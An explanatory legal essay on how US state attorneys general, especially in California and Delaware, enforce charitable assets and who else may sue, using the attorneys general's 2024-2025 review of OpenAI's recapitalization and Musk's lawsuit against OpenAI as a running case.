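# State attorneys general as enforcers of charitable assets: their powers, and who else may sue

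## Why the attorney general speaks for a charity's beneficiaries

Charitable assets are money or property that the holder must use for a charitable purpose, such as relieving poverty, advancing education or promoting health. In the United States, if the holder uses them for anything else, the state attorney general, who is the state's chief legal officer, is the main person who can sue, and for many charities the only one. In California alone, registered charities reported about $907 billion in assets for 2017, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Guide for Charities*. This role drew unusual attention in 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the recapitalization of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in which a nonprofit controls the for-profit arm.

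### The enforcement gap

Most people who manage someone else's money answer to a person with a reason to check on them. Shareholders can sue company directors who enrich themselves, and a named beneficiary can sue the trustee of a family trust who does the same. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court (1997) said that only the beneficiary, or someone suing on the beneficiary's behalf, can enforce a private trust.

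A nonprofit corporation issues no stock and pays no dividends, so no owner loses money when the board wastes the charity's assets. Its beneficiaries are a class without fixed members, such as the needy students of a county or people who may one day have cancer. Any of them might receive help, but usually none can show a right to it. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court said in *Pruner Estate* (1957), quoted in *Charitable Trusts and Organizations and the Role of Pennsylvania's Attorney General* (2018), that private parties have too little money at stake to police a charitable trust, so the state has to do it.

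The attorney general represents the public and is not the charity's lawyer. In *Estate of Feinstein* (1987), a Pennsylvania court held that a charity's failure to object did not weaken the attorney general's objection. For example, the office can challenge a lawyer's fee that the charity would rather pay than dispute.

### From the Crown to the states

In England, the Crown filled the role of the missing plaintiff. The Court of Chancery began to enforce charitable trusts for the poor and for churches in the fifteenth century. The attorney general, then the Crown's senior lawyer, brought some of the cases and gradually became the main guardian of charitable property, according to Carlson and Calder (2018), in *Protection and Regulation of Nonprofits and Charitable Assets*. The legal basis was the king's position as parens patriae ("parent of the country"), the protector of people and interests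 that could not protect themselves. According to Blackstone's eighteenth-century *Commentaries*, the king supervised all charities through his chancellor, and the attorney general filed a complaint in Chancery in the Crown's name where necessary. Lord Eldon, a later chancellor, called the king himself the constitutional trustee of gifts made to charity in general with no trustee named, in a passage that MacRae quotes in explaining the law of Jersey in *The Attorney General's Role in Relation to Charities*.

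After the Revolution, American courts at first refused to recognize a common-law power to enforce charitable trusts. The US Supreme Court settled in *Vidal v. Girard's Executors* (1844) that such trusts were enforceable even without a statute, and in many states the attorney general then took on the job of enforcing them. New York's courts had trouble with trusts for indefinite beneficiaries, and the legislature began to fix the problem only with the Tilden Act of 1893, as a New York court recounted in *Lefkowitz v. Lebensfeld*.

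The inherited power let the attorney general sue but provided no routine way to learn what charities were doing. New Hampshire passed the first registration and reporting statute for charitable trusts in 1943, and other states followed. Carlson and Calder count thirteen states that required charitable trusts to register in 2018. In the other states, the attorney general had to wait for someone to report a problem.

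States also use the term parens patriae for a broader kind of suit, in which the state asserts its own interest in its residents' health, comfort or welfare. The best-known modern campaigns by attorneys general, over tobacco (a $246 billion settlement in 1998) and Microsoft's market power, are closer to this kind of suit. A charity case is narrower because the attorney general enforces a purpose that already attaches to particular property. The people that purpose serves may be few or may live in another state. The American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars, and the law professor Evelyn Brody, in *Whose Public?* (2004), agree that the assets do not belong to the government.

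Protecting a charity's beneficiaries is easily confused with protecting the wider public. In 2002 Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court to stop the Milton Hershey School Trust from selling its controlling stake in Hershey Foods. In his petition, he claimed a duty to protect the public from "social and economic disadvantages" that a charity's activities might cause. Local jobs are a concern of the wider public, but the trust existed to support a school, and its trustees wanted to sell in order to diversify an investment worth more than $5 billion. The appeals court still read his power broadly, holding that the attorney general may ask whether a trustee's decision harms the public interest even where the trust document permits it. Brody treats the case as a warning about how far the attorney general's role can expand.

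### Trusts and corporations

Charities take two main legal forms. In a charitable trust, a trustee holds title to property and must use it for the purpose in the founding document, which the trustee usually cannot amend. Most American charities are corporations. A charitable corporation owns its property outright, acts through a board of directors, and can typically amend its articles, including the clause that states its purpose.

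This difference lets corporate charities argue that they don't need an attorney general, because a corporation that is itself the beneficiary of its property can look after its own interests. But Brody points out that nobody would then supervise the board. If the corporation is instead a means of benefiting the public, the case for a public enforcer is the same as it is for a trust. American law has mostly taken this second view, and the American Law Institute describes the attorney general's authority as covering all charities regardless of legal form. New York's highest court reached a similar result on narrower grounds in *St. Joseph's Hospital v. Bennett* (1939). It held that a hospital corporation that accepted a gift for a stated purpose was not technically a trustee, but could not spend the money on something else without a court's permission.

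The legal form of a charity still matters when it wants to change its mission. In 1986 Massachusetts's highest court allowed a nonprofit hospital's board to adopt new purposes for its future activities and gifts, over the attorney general's objection. California courts have been stricter about money a charity already has. Donations that a corporation received before it changed its purposes must still be used for the old ones. A California board can dissolve its charity, but the assets must go to another nonprofit with the same or similar purposes.

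Cy pres (from the French for "as near as possible") is a court's power to redirect charitable assets when their purpose has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or, under the modern rule, wasteful to carry out. The court must choose a new purpose as close to the original as it can find.

### Who may sue

The American Law Institute publishes summaries of American law called Restatements, which are not binding in themselves but which courts often follow. Section 94(2) of its Restatement (Third) of Trusts limits suits to enforce a charitable trust to the attorney general or another appropriate public officer, a co-trustee or successor trustee, the settlor (the person who created the trust), and anyone else with a "special interest" in enforcement. A special interest is a stake in the charity definite enough, and different enough from the general public's, for a court to let its holder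 sue. Settlors are a recent addition to the list, since the older Restatement (Second), whose text appears in GRSM's *Charitable Trusts, Standing, and the Special Interest Doctrine*, did not include settlors as such.

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Charitable Nonprofit Organizations* (2021) covers corporations as well as trusts. The draft text of its section 5.01 gives the attorney general authority to protect charitable assets and to seek relief in court. It also gives the attorney general a right to notice of any court proceeding that bears on the protection of those assets, a right to intervene in it, and the investigative powers needed to exercise this authority and these rights. A separate chapter describes four kinds of suit that some private parties may bring or join: against a charity directly, on the charity's behalf, to enforce the purposes of its assets,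 and to modify those purposes.

The attorney general's authority to sue is now near-exclusive. Older law would justify calling it exclusive, but co-trustees, some directors and, in many states, donors who created a trust can now sue too. These exceptions are narrow, and a private plaintiff who fits one of them must still bring the attorney general into the case. In 23 states, by Carlson and Calder's count, the attorney general also shares the regulation of charitable fundraising with another state office, usually the secretary of state.

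### What an attorney general can do

Section 12598 of the California Government Code, part of the state's Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act (the Supervision Act), gives the attorney general primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and for protecting the assets of nonprofit public benefit corporations, California's name for charitable corporations. The statute adds to the office's common-law powers rather than replacing them. For example, hospitals and educational institutions need not register, but a California court held in 1968 that the attorney general's authority extends to trusts exempt from the Act. The attorney general has much less power over religious corporations and cannot sue to recover their losses from self-dealing or mismanagement, but can still act against false financial statements and deceptive fundraising.

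A case often starts with a complaint, which may be anonymous, from a director, employee, donor or journalist. The attorney general can also investigate a charity's transactions and relationships without a complaint, under section 12588 of the California Government Code. The office often begins by writing to the charity to ask for records. A charity that does not produce them risks penalties and suspension of its registration, which would bar it from soliciting donations. Auditors and lawyers then interview directors and staff, and may subpoena records from banks or other third parties. The California Department of Justice estimates that an audit takes from six months to a few years. Many audits are resolved informally, and the findings stay confidential unless the attorney general files a formal action.

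In court the attorney general can bring a case or take part in someone else's. One provision gives the office particular weight: under section 12591 of the Government Code, a court has no jurisdiction to modify or terminate a charitable trust unless the attorney general is a party. The office can object to a proposed transaction, and a public benefit corporation with any assets needs its written consent to convert into a business corporation. It can ask a judge for:

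- an injunction forbidding a particular act;
- the return of charitable funds, with lost income and interest;
- the removal of directors and officers;
- the involuntary dissolution of the charity.

Section 12591.1 of the Government Code adds a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for anyone who violates the Act with intent to deceive or defraud. When the attorney general wins, the defendants pay the state's reasonable legal fees and the cost of its auditors and experts. If the suit was frivolous or brought in bad faith, the court may award the charity its costs.

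The Supervision Act also covers charities from other states. A corporation formed elsewhere must register if it holds charitable assets in California or does business there, which includes having an office or employees in the state, holding board meetings there or actively soliciting Californians. A "donate" button on a website is not enough by itself. More importantly, California may apply its own corporate law to an out-of-state nonprofit when vital California interests are at stake, particularly if the nonprofit has little contact with the state where it was incorporated. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation based in San Francisco, so it faced the attorneys general of both states at once.

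None of this lets the attorney general's office run a charity. The office owes no fiduciary duty to the charities it supervises, and it may not overrule a board on matters within the board's discretion, such as ordinary operating decisions. Only a court can order a remedy, and courts in Pennsylvania and Massachusetts have held that a judge need not accept a settlement just because the attorney general has. In *Lefkowitz v. Lebensfeld* (1980), New York's highest court refused to let the attorney general enforce rights that several charities had as shareholders of a company, distinguishing this from enforcing a gift or a trust. The distinction could matter a good deal to a charity whose main asset is stock.

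### The case for a single enforcer, and its cost

In *State of Del. Ex Rel. Gebelein v. Florida First Nat. Bank* (1979), a Florida court explained why one official should hold so much of this power. Following a standard treatise on trusts, it reasoned that the people a charity might help are numerous, changing and uncertain, so a single authority should decide when to enforce. Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, which provides some accountability, but they cannot judge an investigation that ends in a confidential settlement.

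A second reason is to protect charities from harassing lawsuits. If anyone could sue, every disappointed scholarship applicant could make a foundation pay for a legal defense out of money meant for scholarships. This is a good argument for screening private plaintiffs but a weaker one for excluding them, since courts already screen them with the special-interest test.

Having the attorney general speak for beneficiaries also provides finality, because a charity that settles with the attorney general needs to know that no one else will reopen the matter. In Jersey, according to MacRae, if the attorney general agrees to vary a trust on behalf of charity in general and the change turns out to be a bad one, only the attorney general or a successor could challenge it. MacRae thinks such a challenge extremely unlikely, so the rule protects poor settlements as well as sound ones. Finality also depends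 on the attorney general taking part. The Texas Attorney General's *A Guide to Charitable Trust Case Review* (2010) warns that no statute of limitations binds the office in these cases, and that the office can void a judgment or settlement reached without the required notice.

The main drawback of the arrangement is that the attorney general may decline to act. Under the Texas guide, staff choosing investigations are to consider the amount of money involved, the deterrent value, the chance of winning, the staff time, public pressure, and even whether the case would be professionally rewarding. Pennsylvania's office likewise weighs the expense of enforcement against the practical benefit. These are reasonable ways to ration a small budget, but they mean that a real breach can go without a remedy because it is small or hard to prove. Unlike a defrauded consumer, a charity's beneficiary usually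 cannot hire a lawyer and sue when the attorney general declines to act.

Two cases show that private plaintiffs gain little when the attorney general stays out of a suit or opposes it. In Missouri, a class of plaintiffs alleged that the trustee of a charitable trust had never run the trust's farm as a stock ranch and had never given the children of two counties any help with higher education. The attorney general joined the trustee in asking for dismissal. The state's Supreme Court agreed in *State ex rel. Jeremiah W. (Jay) Nixon, Attorney General* that the class had no standing, and the allegations never went to trial. In Connecticut, an heir, alumni donors and students sued Yale and argued that people with a special interest should be able to step in when the attorney general chooses not to participate. The appellate court, whose opinion appears in CALI's *Supervision/Enforcement of Charitable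 Trusts*, upheld the dismissal of their suit.

Courts will rarely order an attorney general to bring a particular case. Some of the law sounds mandatory, since the Massachusetts statute provides that the attorney general "shall enforce" the proper use of charitable funds, and California's guide describes a duty as well as a right. But courts generally treat the decision to sue as a matter of judgment, and mandamus, the usual order for compelling an official to act, is for duties that leave no choice. People who think a charity is misusing its assets have to persuade the office to act or establish their own standing to sue.

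## How a transfer of charitable assets is reviewed in California and Delaware

Under section 5913 of California's Corporations Code, a nonprofit public benefit corporation must give the attorney general written notice 20 days before it sells, leases, exchanges or otherwise disposes of all or substantially all of its assets. Routine transactions are exempt, and the attorney general can waive the requirement in writing. Delaware has no general notice rule. Its attorney general relies on common-law powers and first learned of OpenAI's plan from the news.

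### California's 20 days

The attorney general's regulations, *Notices and Requests to the Attorney General*, set out what the notice must contain. The charity must describe the transaction in enough detail for the office to evaluate it, give the date and place, and state whether it wants an approval, a waiver or some other action. It must also disclose all "material facts", meaning whatever would matter to a reasonable person deciding whether to go ahead, including any opposition the charity knows of or expects. If someone affiliated with the charity stands to gain from the deal, the notice must also give the price, an estimate of fair market value, the alternatives the board considered, and its reasons for rejecting them. The notice normally goes into a public file.

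An incomplete notice does not count as filed, so it should not start the 20 days. The office acknowledges each notice by email, but the email does not mean that the notice is complete.

Section 5913 gives the attorney general 20 days to review a proposed transfer but no power to veto it. During that time the office can ask for missing facts, press the charity to change the terms, or ask a court for an injunction. If it does nothing, the charity can go ahead when the period ends. Nothing in the section treats the office's silence as consent, and the attorney general can still sue later. By then, though, the buyer has the assets, and undoing the sale is harder than stopping it would have been.

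Delay is riskier for the office when a director has a material financial interest in the transaction. Once the charity files a notice disclosing that interest, the attorney general has two years to sue over the self-dealing. If the office approves the transaction, no court can grant a remedy for the self-dealing.

Nonprofits that run hospitals and other health facilities face a stricter rule. Section 5914 requires them to get the attorney general's written consent before they enter into an agreement with a for-profit buyer. The rule covers transfers of control as well as property, and it applies to a "material amount" of assets, a lower threshold than "substantially all". The legislature went further after a wave of health conversions in the 1990s put very large sums at stake. Blue Cross of California, for example, moved assets to a for-profit subsidiary and later gave more than $3 billion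 in stock to two foundations, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Delaware's legislators passed their own law on health conversions in 2004. In the preamble to *An Act to Amend Title 29 of the Delaware Code*, they described the trend as the most intensive conversion of charitable assets in American history.

### How the review can fail

The regulations define "substantially all" as 75% or more of the value of everything the charity holds, by either book value or market value, at the time of the notice or at any point in the six months before it. A charity can therefore dispose of 70% of its assets without giving notice under this rule. The charity is the first to judge whether it has reached 75%, and one whose main asset is hard to value can more easily argue that it has not. California is stricter with mutual benefit corporations, which are nonprofits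 that serve their own members. Section 7913 requires them to give notice before disposing of any property they hold in charitable trust.

The regulations forbid splitting a transfer into stages to stay under the threshold. The attorney general treats related transfers as one. To decide whether transfers are related, the office considers whether the same parties are involved, whether one deal depends on another, and whether the board has begun to wind the charity down. But someone in the office has to notice the connection, perhaps years later.

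The important transfer can come early, as it did at OpenAI. In 2019 its nonprofit moved certain assets into a new for-profit company that capped its investors' returns, and received a capped stake in exchange. OpenAI's lawyers later defended the exchange in a letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, titled *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). They wrote that an independent valuation had supported it and that OpenAI had reported the new structure to his office. The report they cited was dated November 2020, more than a year and a half after OpenAI announced the structure. By 2025 the nonprofit's main asset was its stake in the for-profit company.

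The timing of the notice is another weakness. Section 5913 requires notice 20 days before the transfer, not before the contract. A board can therefore sign a final agreement with a buyer and then tell the attorney general three weeks before closing, when any change means renegotiating the deal. The health-facility rule avoids this by requiring the attorney general's consent before the agreement. Section 5913 also contains no penalty for a charity that skips the notice, so the attorney general would have to rely on general powers under the Supervision Act.

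### Delaware's common-law review

The Urban Institute, a research organization, counts 23 states with rules on the sale of assets by nonprofits. Its *State of the Nonprofit Regulatory Environment in Delaware* lists no such rule for Delaware. Under section 271 of Delaware's corporation law, a corporation's board and its stockholders or members decide whether to sell substantially all of its assets. Section 363 bars a nonprofit corporation from merging with a Delaware public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with shareholders and a stated public purpose), but does not stop it from owning one.

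Health care is again the exception. Under the Delaware Code's *Not-for-profit Healthcare Conversions* subchapter, a nonprofit health provider or insurer must give the attorney general at least 180 days' notice before a conversion closes. The attorney general makes the first estimate of how much of the entity's value belongs to the public, and the Court of Chancery approves it. The money goes to a new foundation independent of the buyer.

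The 2004 act required notice "within" 180 days before closing, so notice given the day before closing would have complied. The legislature corrected this apparent drafting error in 2018. In 2026 it barred for-profit buyers from taking over nonprofit acute care hospitals until July 2028. It also extended the conversion rules to deals made through affiliates. According to the synopsis of the 2026 hospital bill, this was to prevent anyone from avoiding review by using shell companies.

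For every other charity, the attorney general's authority comes from the common law. In *Wier v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (1979), the Delaware Court of Chancery considered who should run the medical charity that Howard Hughes had founded. Hughes, its sole trustee, died in 1976 without naming a successor, and an executive committee then amended the charter to put itself in charge. The attorney general and the administrator of Hughes's estate sued together, and the charity never disputed the attorney general's right to sue. The court dismissed the administrator, holding that only the attorney general may bring actions to enforce charitable trusts, and it adopted the Florida court's reasoning about a shifting class of beneficiaries.

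In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court explained how this role applies to a large transaction. The Kirby family's foundation held about 80% of its assets in shares of Alleghany, a company chaired by one of the foundation's directors. In 1985 the foundation swapped these shares for American Express shares that Alleghany owned. All four foundation directors held large blocks of Alleghany stock, and the foundation never hired an investment bank to judge whether the swap was fair. The attorney general challenged the swap and argued for the strict rules of trust law, which almost never allow a trustee to deal with himself.

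The court chose the more flexible rules of corporate law. A charity's directors may approve a transaction in which they have an interest if it is fair to the charity, as assessed by either independent directors or a court. The charity's beneficiaries are in a position like that of shareholders in a business, and the attorney general represents them. An attorney general who fails to challenge such a transaction effectively ratifies it on their behalf, so a failure to object has more legal effect in Delaware than in California. The court found the swap fair because the two sides had exchanged the shares at market prices.

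It also held that the foundation had not disposed of substantially all of its assets. A foundation's business is to hold investments and give away the profits, and it could still do that after exchanging one portfolio for another of similar value. In California, a transfer of 80% of the assets would meet the 75% test regardless of its effect on the charity's purpose, and the foundation would have had to argue that the swap was in the ordinary course of its activities.

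The attorney general complained in *Oberly* that beneficiaries should not have to depend on "the inclination and budget of a public official". The court replied that Delaware law puts this burden on the attorney general, and that even a flat ban on self-interested deals would need someone to enforce it. The court was right, but its answer does not give the attorney general any more money for enforcement.

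Most of the work is on a smaller scale. In *In the Matter of The Stephen A. Marks Foundation, Inc* (2026), a widow asked the Court of Chancery to backdate her election as sole director of her late husband's foundation, which would have covered about $80,000 in donations she had already made. The attorney general accepted her as director but objected to the backdating, and the magistrate recommended denying it. The office knew about the problem because she had petitioned the court and notified the office.

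### OpenAI, October 2024 to October 2025

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened her review on October 9, 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to convert its nonprofit into a public benefit corporation (PBC). Her office hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In December OpenAI published a plan under which a PBC would run the business while the nonprofit pursued charitable projects in fields such as health care and education. The plan would have ended the nonprofit's control of the company.

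In April 2025, more than fifty California foundations, unions and civic groups petitioned Bonta to halt the plan. The San Francisco Foundation's announcement of the petition, *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*, put the nonprofit's assets at up to $300 billion. The petitioners wanted Bonta to value those assets and direct OpenAI to transfer that value to independent nonprofits, as had happened in the health conversions of the 1990s.

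On May 5 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Jennings's office said the two attorneys general had prompted the change, and OpenAI mentioned talks with both offices in a letter to Bonta ten days later. OpenAI also argued in the letter that the health precedents did not apply, because section 5914 covers only health facilities and the nonprofit was not converting. It was right about section 5914, and without that section Bonta had no power to withhold consent to a transfer of assets and would have had to go to court to stop one.

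OpenAI gave California notice of the recapitalization on October 10 and 13, 2025. The resulting agreement, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), or MOU, is dated October 27. On October 28, both attorneys general announced that they would not object, and OpenAI filed the new PBC's certificate of incorporation. OpenAI therefore signed the MOU and formed the PBC before twenty days had passed from either notice, which would have been October 30 for the first and November 2 for the second.

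If section 5913 governed the deal, OpenAI moved too early unless Bonta had waived the rest of the 20-day notice period. The MOU contains no express waiver, and in it he "reserves all rights and waives none". The timing made little practical difference here. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes an investigation lasting a year and a half, and OpenAI had made its biggest concession five months before the formal notice. A charity that attracts no press coverage might get no scrutiny beyond the 20 days.

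### Which state's law

Section 5913 probably did not apply to OpenAI's nonprofit, a Delaware corporation. Section 5914 has a subsection extending it to nonprofits incorporated outside California, but section 5913 does not, which suggests that the legislature did not mean section 5913 to apply to them. The MOU is consistent with this reading, since it relies on the Supervision Act, which covers out-of-state charities, and does not cite section 5913. Someone could still argue that California's vital interests justified applying its corporate law, but the review ended in an agreement and no court ruled on the point.

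OpenAI also argued that the recapitalization was not a sale or a conversion "or anything of the kind". This argument is weaker against section 5913 than against the petition, because section 5913 covers exchanges. By OpenAI's own account, the nonprofit's charitable assets were mainly its stake in the capped-profit company, which it was going to exchange for shares in the PBC. OpenAI would have had a better case under the approach in *Oberly*, because the nonprofit would hold a similar investment for the same purpose.

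This was part of a broader dispute over whether California could police the nonprofit's directors at all. The law of the state where a corporation was formed normally governs its internal affairs. The petitioners argued that this rule did not apply to OpenAI and that Bonta had authority to act. OpenAI declined to argue the question while it was cooperating with both offices, but did not concede it.

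Under the MOU, the directors owe their duties under Delaware law, but the nonprofit acknowledges that it holds charitable assets in California, and both sides accept the San Francisco Superior Court for any dispute. Bonta therefore secured a court in his own state without having to prove that he was entitled to one.

### What the attorneys general obtained

The two offices secured largely the same commitments, and Delaware's were conditions of its Statement of No Objection. Only the nonprofit can appoint the PBC's directors, and it can also remove them. The nonprofit keeps these powers as long as it holds a special class of shares (Class N), and its board decides whether to give them up.

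Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee and members of two advocacy groups, judges the result a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan but still contrary to the charitable mission. It notes that other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Its larger objection is that all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the PBC's board. The terms require only that the nonprofit have two directors who are not on the PBC's board within a year. If the shared directors put the company first, the nonprofit's control means very little. The MOU's main safeguard for directors on both boards is annual training on their duties, which the PBC's own chief compliance officer provides with outside lawyers.

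On safety and security, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's risk thresholds. Jennings presented the priority on safety as a central result of her negotiation, and Not For Private Gain calls the nonprofit's approval rights over safety the most important change from the original plan. The safety rule gives the attorneys general a specific written term to enforce, which a director would breach by letting revenue decide a safety question. Proving a breach would be difficult without records of the committee's reasoning, which Not For Private Gain argues the attorneys general should require. In other areas, such as lobbying, the directors may weigh the mission against profit.

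The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it consents to:

- a change of control of the PBC;
- a change to the PBC's mission;
- a charter amendment that removes its sole right to appoint directors or materially weakens its Class N rights;
- a move of either headquarters out of California.

The regulations' rules on incomplete notices apply, so California has obtained by contract much of what section 5913 probably did not give it. The list also covers decisions that involve no sale of assets. It does not name giving up the Class N shares, although that would probably count as a change of control. But the contract gives California only a right to notice, not a right to refuse. If Bonta or a successor objects, the office has three weeks to prepare a case. It can hire experts for the review, and the nonprofit must reimburse its reasonable costs, which eases the budget problem from *Oberly*.

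The headquarters clause shows that Bonta was bargaining partly for California's residents, as Pennsylvania's attorney general had done for Pennsylvanians over Hershey. Jennings's office describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity", and most of them have no stake in where the company keeps its offices. Several of the MOU's opening paragraphs concern jobs and tax revenue in California.

Outsiders have the least information about the price. The nonprofit received 26% of the PBC, worth about $130 billion, and a warrant for more shares if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Press reports in January 2025 had put its proposed stake at around $30 billion. In exchange, the nonprofit gave up its right to all profits above the investors' caps. OpenAI has not disclosed the details of those caps or the full terms of the warrant, so Not For Private Gain could not tell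 whether the exchange was a good one. It also raises the concern that the warrant rewards the nonprofit for favoring speed over caution. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, had urged both attorneys general to reject an earlier plan for a $100 billion stake.

Under the MOU, Bonta relied "expressly and solely" on information and representations from OpenAI, including that the deal was financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit. He had advisers, and Jennings had Moelis, so OpenAI's claims may still have been checked. The clause mainly protects the state. Bonta's promise not to object depends on OpenAI having left out no material facts, and he could reopen the matter if it had. But he would first have to discover the omission, usually by asking OpenAI. The nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet his office twice a year, and the PBC's senior staff must be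 available every quarter.

The MOU sets no penalty for a breach, and neither party can end it without the other's written consent. It applies only to those two parties. The groups that petitioned Bonta in April 2025 are not parties, and nothing in the MOU gives them a right to enforce it.

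## When donors, directors and others may sue

The groups that petitioned California's attorney general over OpenAI in April 2025 had no obvious way to sue the company themselves. Section 5142 of the state's Corporations Code lists who may ask a court to remedy a breach of charitable trust by a nonprofit public benefit corporation:

- the corporation, or a member suing in its name;
- an officer;
- a director;
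- a person with a reversionary, contractual or property interest in the assets;
- the attorney general, or a relator, meaning a private person whom the attorney general permits to sue in the state's name.

A reversionary interest is a right to take property back if the charity breaks a condition of the gift. Before the legislature passed this list in 1978, the equivalent statutes named only the attorney general, as Chief Justice Guerrero explained in *Turner v. Victoria* (2023). The list still leaves out a charity's beneficiaries and donors who kept no interest in what they gave.

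### Directors

A California director can sue the rest of the board without the attorney general's permission. The rule goes back to *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons* (1964), in which a minority of the college's trustees sued the majority to stop an alleged diversion of its assets. The California Supreme Court let the suit proceed although the attorney general had decided not to sue and had not consented. It reasoned that an attorney general may never hear of the wrongdoing, may not know the charity well enough to see why the wrongdoing matters, and may find it burdensome to sue unless the harm to the public is serious. The court also noted that trustees are few, have a duty to manage the charity, and are in the best position to notice a breach.

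Debra Turner lost her seat on the board of her partner's charitable foundation after suing her fellow directors. Her partner, the philanthropist Conrad Prebys, left a trust that was to pay certain people and give the rest to the foundation. He had cut his son out two years before he died, and the son prepared to contest this. Laurie Victoria, who was both the trustee and a director of the foundation, wanted to settle. Turner was the only director to object. The board authorized up to $12 million plus estate taxes, and Victoria settled for $15 million in all, of which $9 million went to the son. The settlement reduced the amount left for the foundation.

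Turner sued the other four directors in May 2017. At the board's election that November, the four nominated and seconded one another, and nobody nominated her. The trial court then dismissed her claims because she was no longer a director. The appeals court agreed, borrowing a rule from business law that a shareholder who no longer owns shares cannot continue a suit on the company's behalf.

The state's Supreme Court unanimously reversed. The statute on shareholder suits covers actions "instituted or maintained", but section 5142 says that a director may "bring" one, so the plaintiff needs to be a director only on the day of filing. Guerrero put more weight on the purpose of the law. If a suit ended when the plaintiff stopped being a director, accused directors could stop it by voting the plaintiff out, and few directors would risk filing. The comparison with shareholders was also poor, because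 a shareholder who sells no longer has a financial stake in the case, while most charity directors are volunteers who never had one.

The defendants suggested an exception for directors whom a board removes in bad faith. The court rejected it because a former director can rarely prove why the others voted as they did. The court's rule protects even a director who resigns after filing suit.

The decision came six years after Turner sued, and it established only that she could continue her suit. The court assumed her allegations were true and did not decide whether the settlement was improper. A director who claims self-dealing must also join the attorney general as a party, and California's statute does not let a director file suit after leaving the board. The American Law Institute's Restatement on charitable nonprofits, however, would let former directors file if they lost their seats for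 trying to address the harm.

### Donors

Donors are in a weaker position, because traditional law treats a completed gift as the public's concern and no longer the donor's. The Connecticut Supreme Court applied this rule in *Carl J. Herzog Foundation v. University of Bridgeport* (1997). The foundation had paid for scholarships in medical fields, and the university later closed its nursing school. The court held that the foundation had no standing, because it had not reserved a right to enforce the gift and the attorney general could enforce it.

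A New York appeals court took the opposite view in *Smithers v. St. Luke's-Roosevelt Hospital Center* (2001). R. Brinkley Smithers had pledged $10 million to a hospital for an alcoholism treatment center. After he died, his widow sued on behalf of his estate, alleging that the hospital had misused the gift. The court let her proceed even though the attorney general could also act, reasoning that a donor is more likely than a public official to monitor a particular gift.

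The law has since moved toward *Smithers*. Section 405(c) of the Uniform Trust Code, a model statute that most states have adopted in some form, lets the settlor of a charitable trust sue to enforce it. This is less helpful to donors to charitable corporations, because their gifts do not always create trusts. A donor is safer with a written gift agreement that states the gift's purpose and reserves the donor's right to enforce it. In California, such an agreement should also give the donor the "contractual" interest that section 5142 requires.

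In *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (2005), a California appeals court held that the attorney general's power to enforce a charitable trust did not prevent the donor from enforcing it too. The donor had endowed a chair in cardiothoracic surgery to support basic research, with the money to go to another California medical school if UCLA did not meet the conditions. It sued, claiming that UCLA had not hired a qualified person.

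Many donors attach no terms to their gifts, and their suits usually fail as a result. Under the Restatement (Third) of Trusts, a gift for a charity's general purposes does not create a trust, while a gift to a hospital "to support medical research" does. The two kinds of gift are hard to tell apart when a charity has only one purpose, and much of Elon Musk's case against OpenAI depended on the distinction.

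### People with a special interest

Someone who is neither an insider nor a donor can try to show a special interest. Blasko, Crossley and Lloyd, in *Standing to Sue in the Charitable Sector* (1993), identified five factors that courts weigh:

- how extraordinary the charity's conduct and the requested remedy are;
- whether there is fraud or other misconduct;
- whether the attorney general is available and effective;
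- the nature of the class that the charity benefits, and its relationship to the charity;
- the particular circumstances of the case.

Students and alumni donors lost their suit over Yale's divinity school in *Russell v. Yale University* (1999) because a close connection to a charity is not enough to give someone standing to sue.

In *Kapiolani Park Preservation Society v. City and County of Honolulu* (1988), the city planned to lease part of a park it held in trust for the public for use as a restaurant. The attorney general did not challenge the lease, and Hawaii's Supreme Court allowed a citizens' group to do so because the public would otherwise have had no remedy. The decision is harder to apply to a private charity because the trustee was a government. A plaintiff who relies on it must also show that the attorney general will not act, which is difficult when an investigation is confidential.

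### Relators

People who lack standing can ask the attorney general for permission to sue as relators. In California, the applicant must explain why the suit should be brought in the people's name and serve the application on the proposed defendant, who has 15 days to object. A successful applicant must post a $500 undertaking and provide sureties for the costs of the case.

The attorney general can rewrite a relator's complaint, take over the case or drop it at any stage. The process is therefore of little use when the attorney general is reluctant to sue, though it may help when the office agrees with the case but lacks staff. Even then it saves limited staff time, because the office has to review the application and monitor the suit. In *Turner*, the attorney general opposed sending former directors through the relator process, arguing that it would add to his work. Guerrero also noted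 that it is uncertain whether a relator who wins can recover legal fees. The petitioners of April 2025 could have applied, but they would have been paying for a case that Bonta could end at any time.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million. He left its board in 2018, so he could not sue as a director. He sued in February 2024, withdrew the suit in June and filed a new one in August, according to Fortune (2025). He claimed that he had given the money on the conditions that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and be open source, and that OpenAI had broken both.

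In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while Musk's lawsuit was pending. She wrote in her order that it was a "toss-up" whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, Law360 reported in *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She offered an early trial because of the public interest at stake. Musk had made California's attorney general a party to the case, but the attorney general asked to be dismissed from it and reached his own agreement with OpenAI that October.

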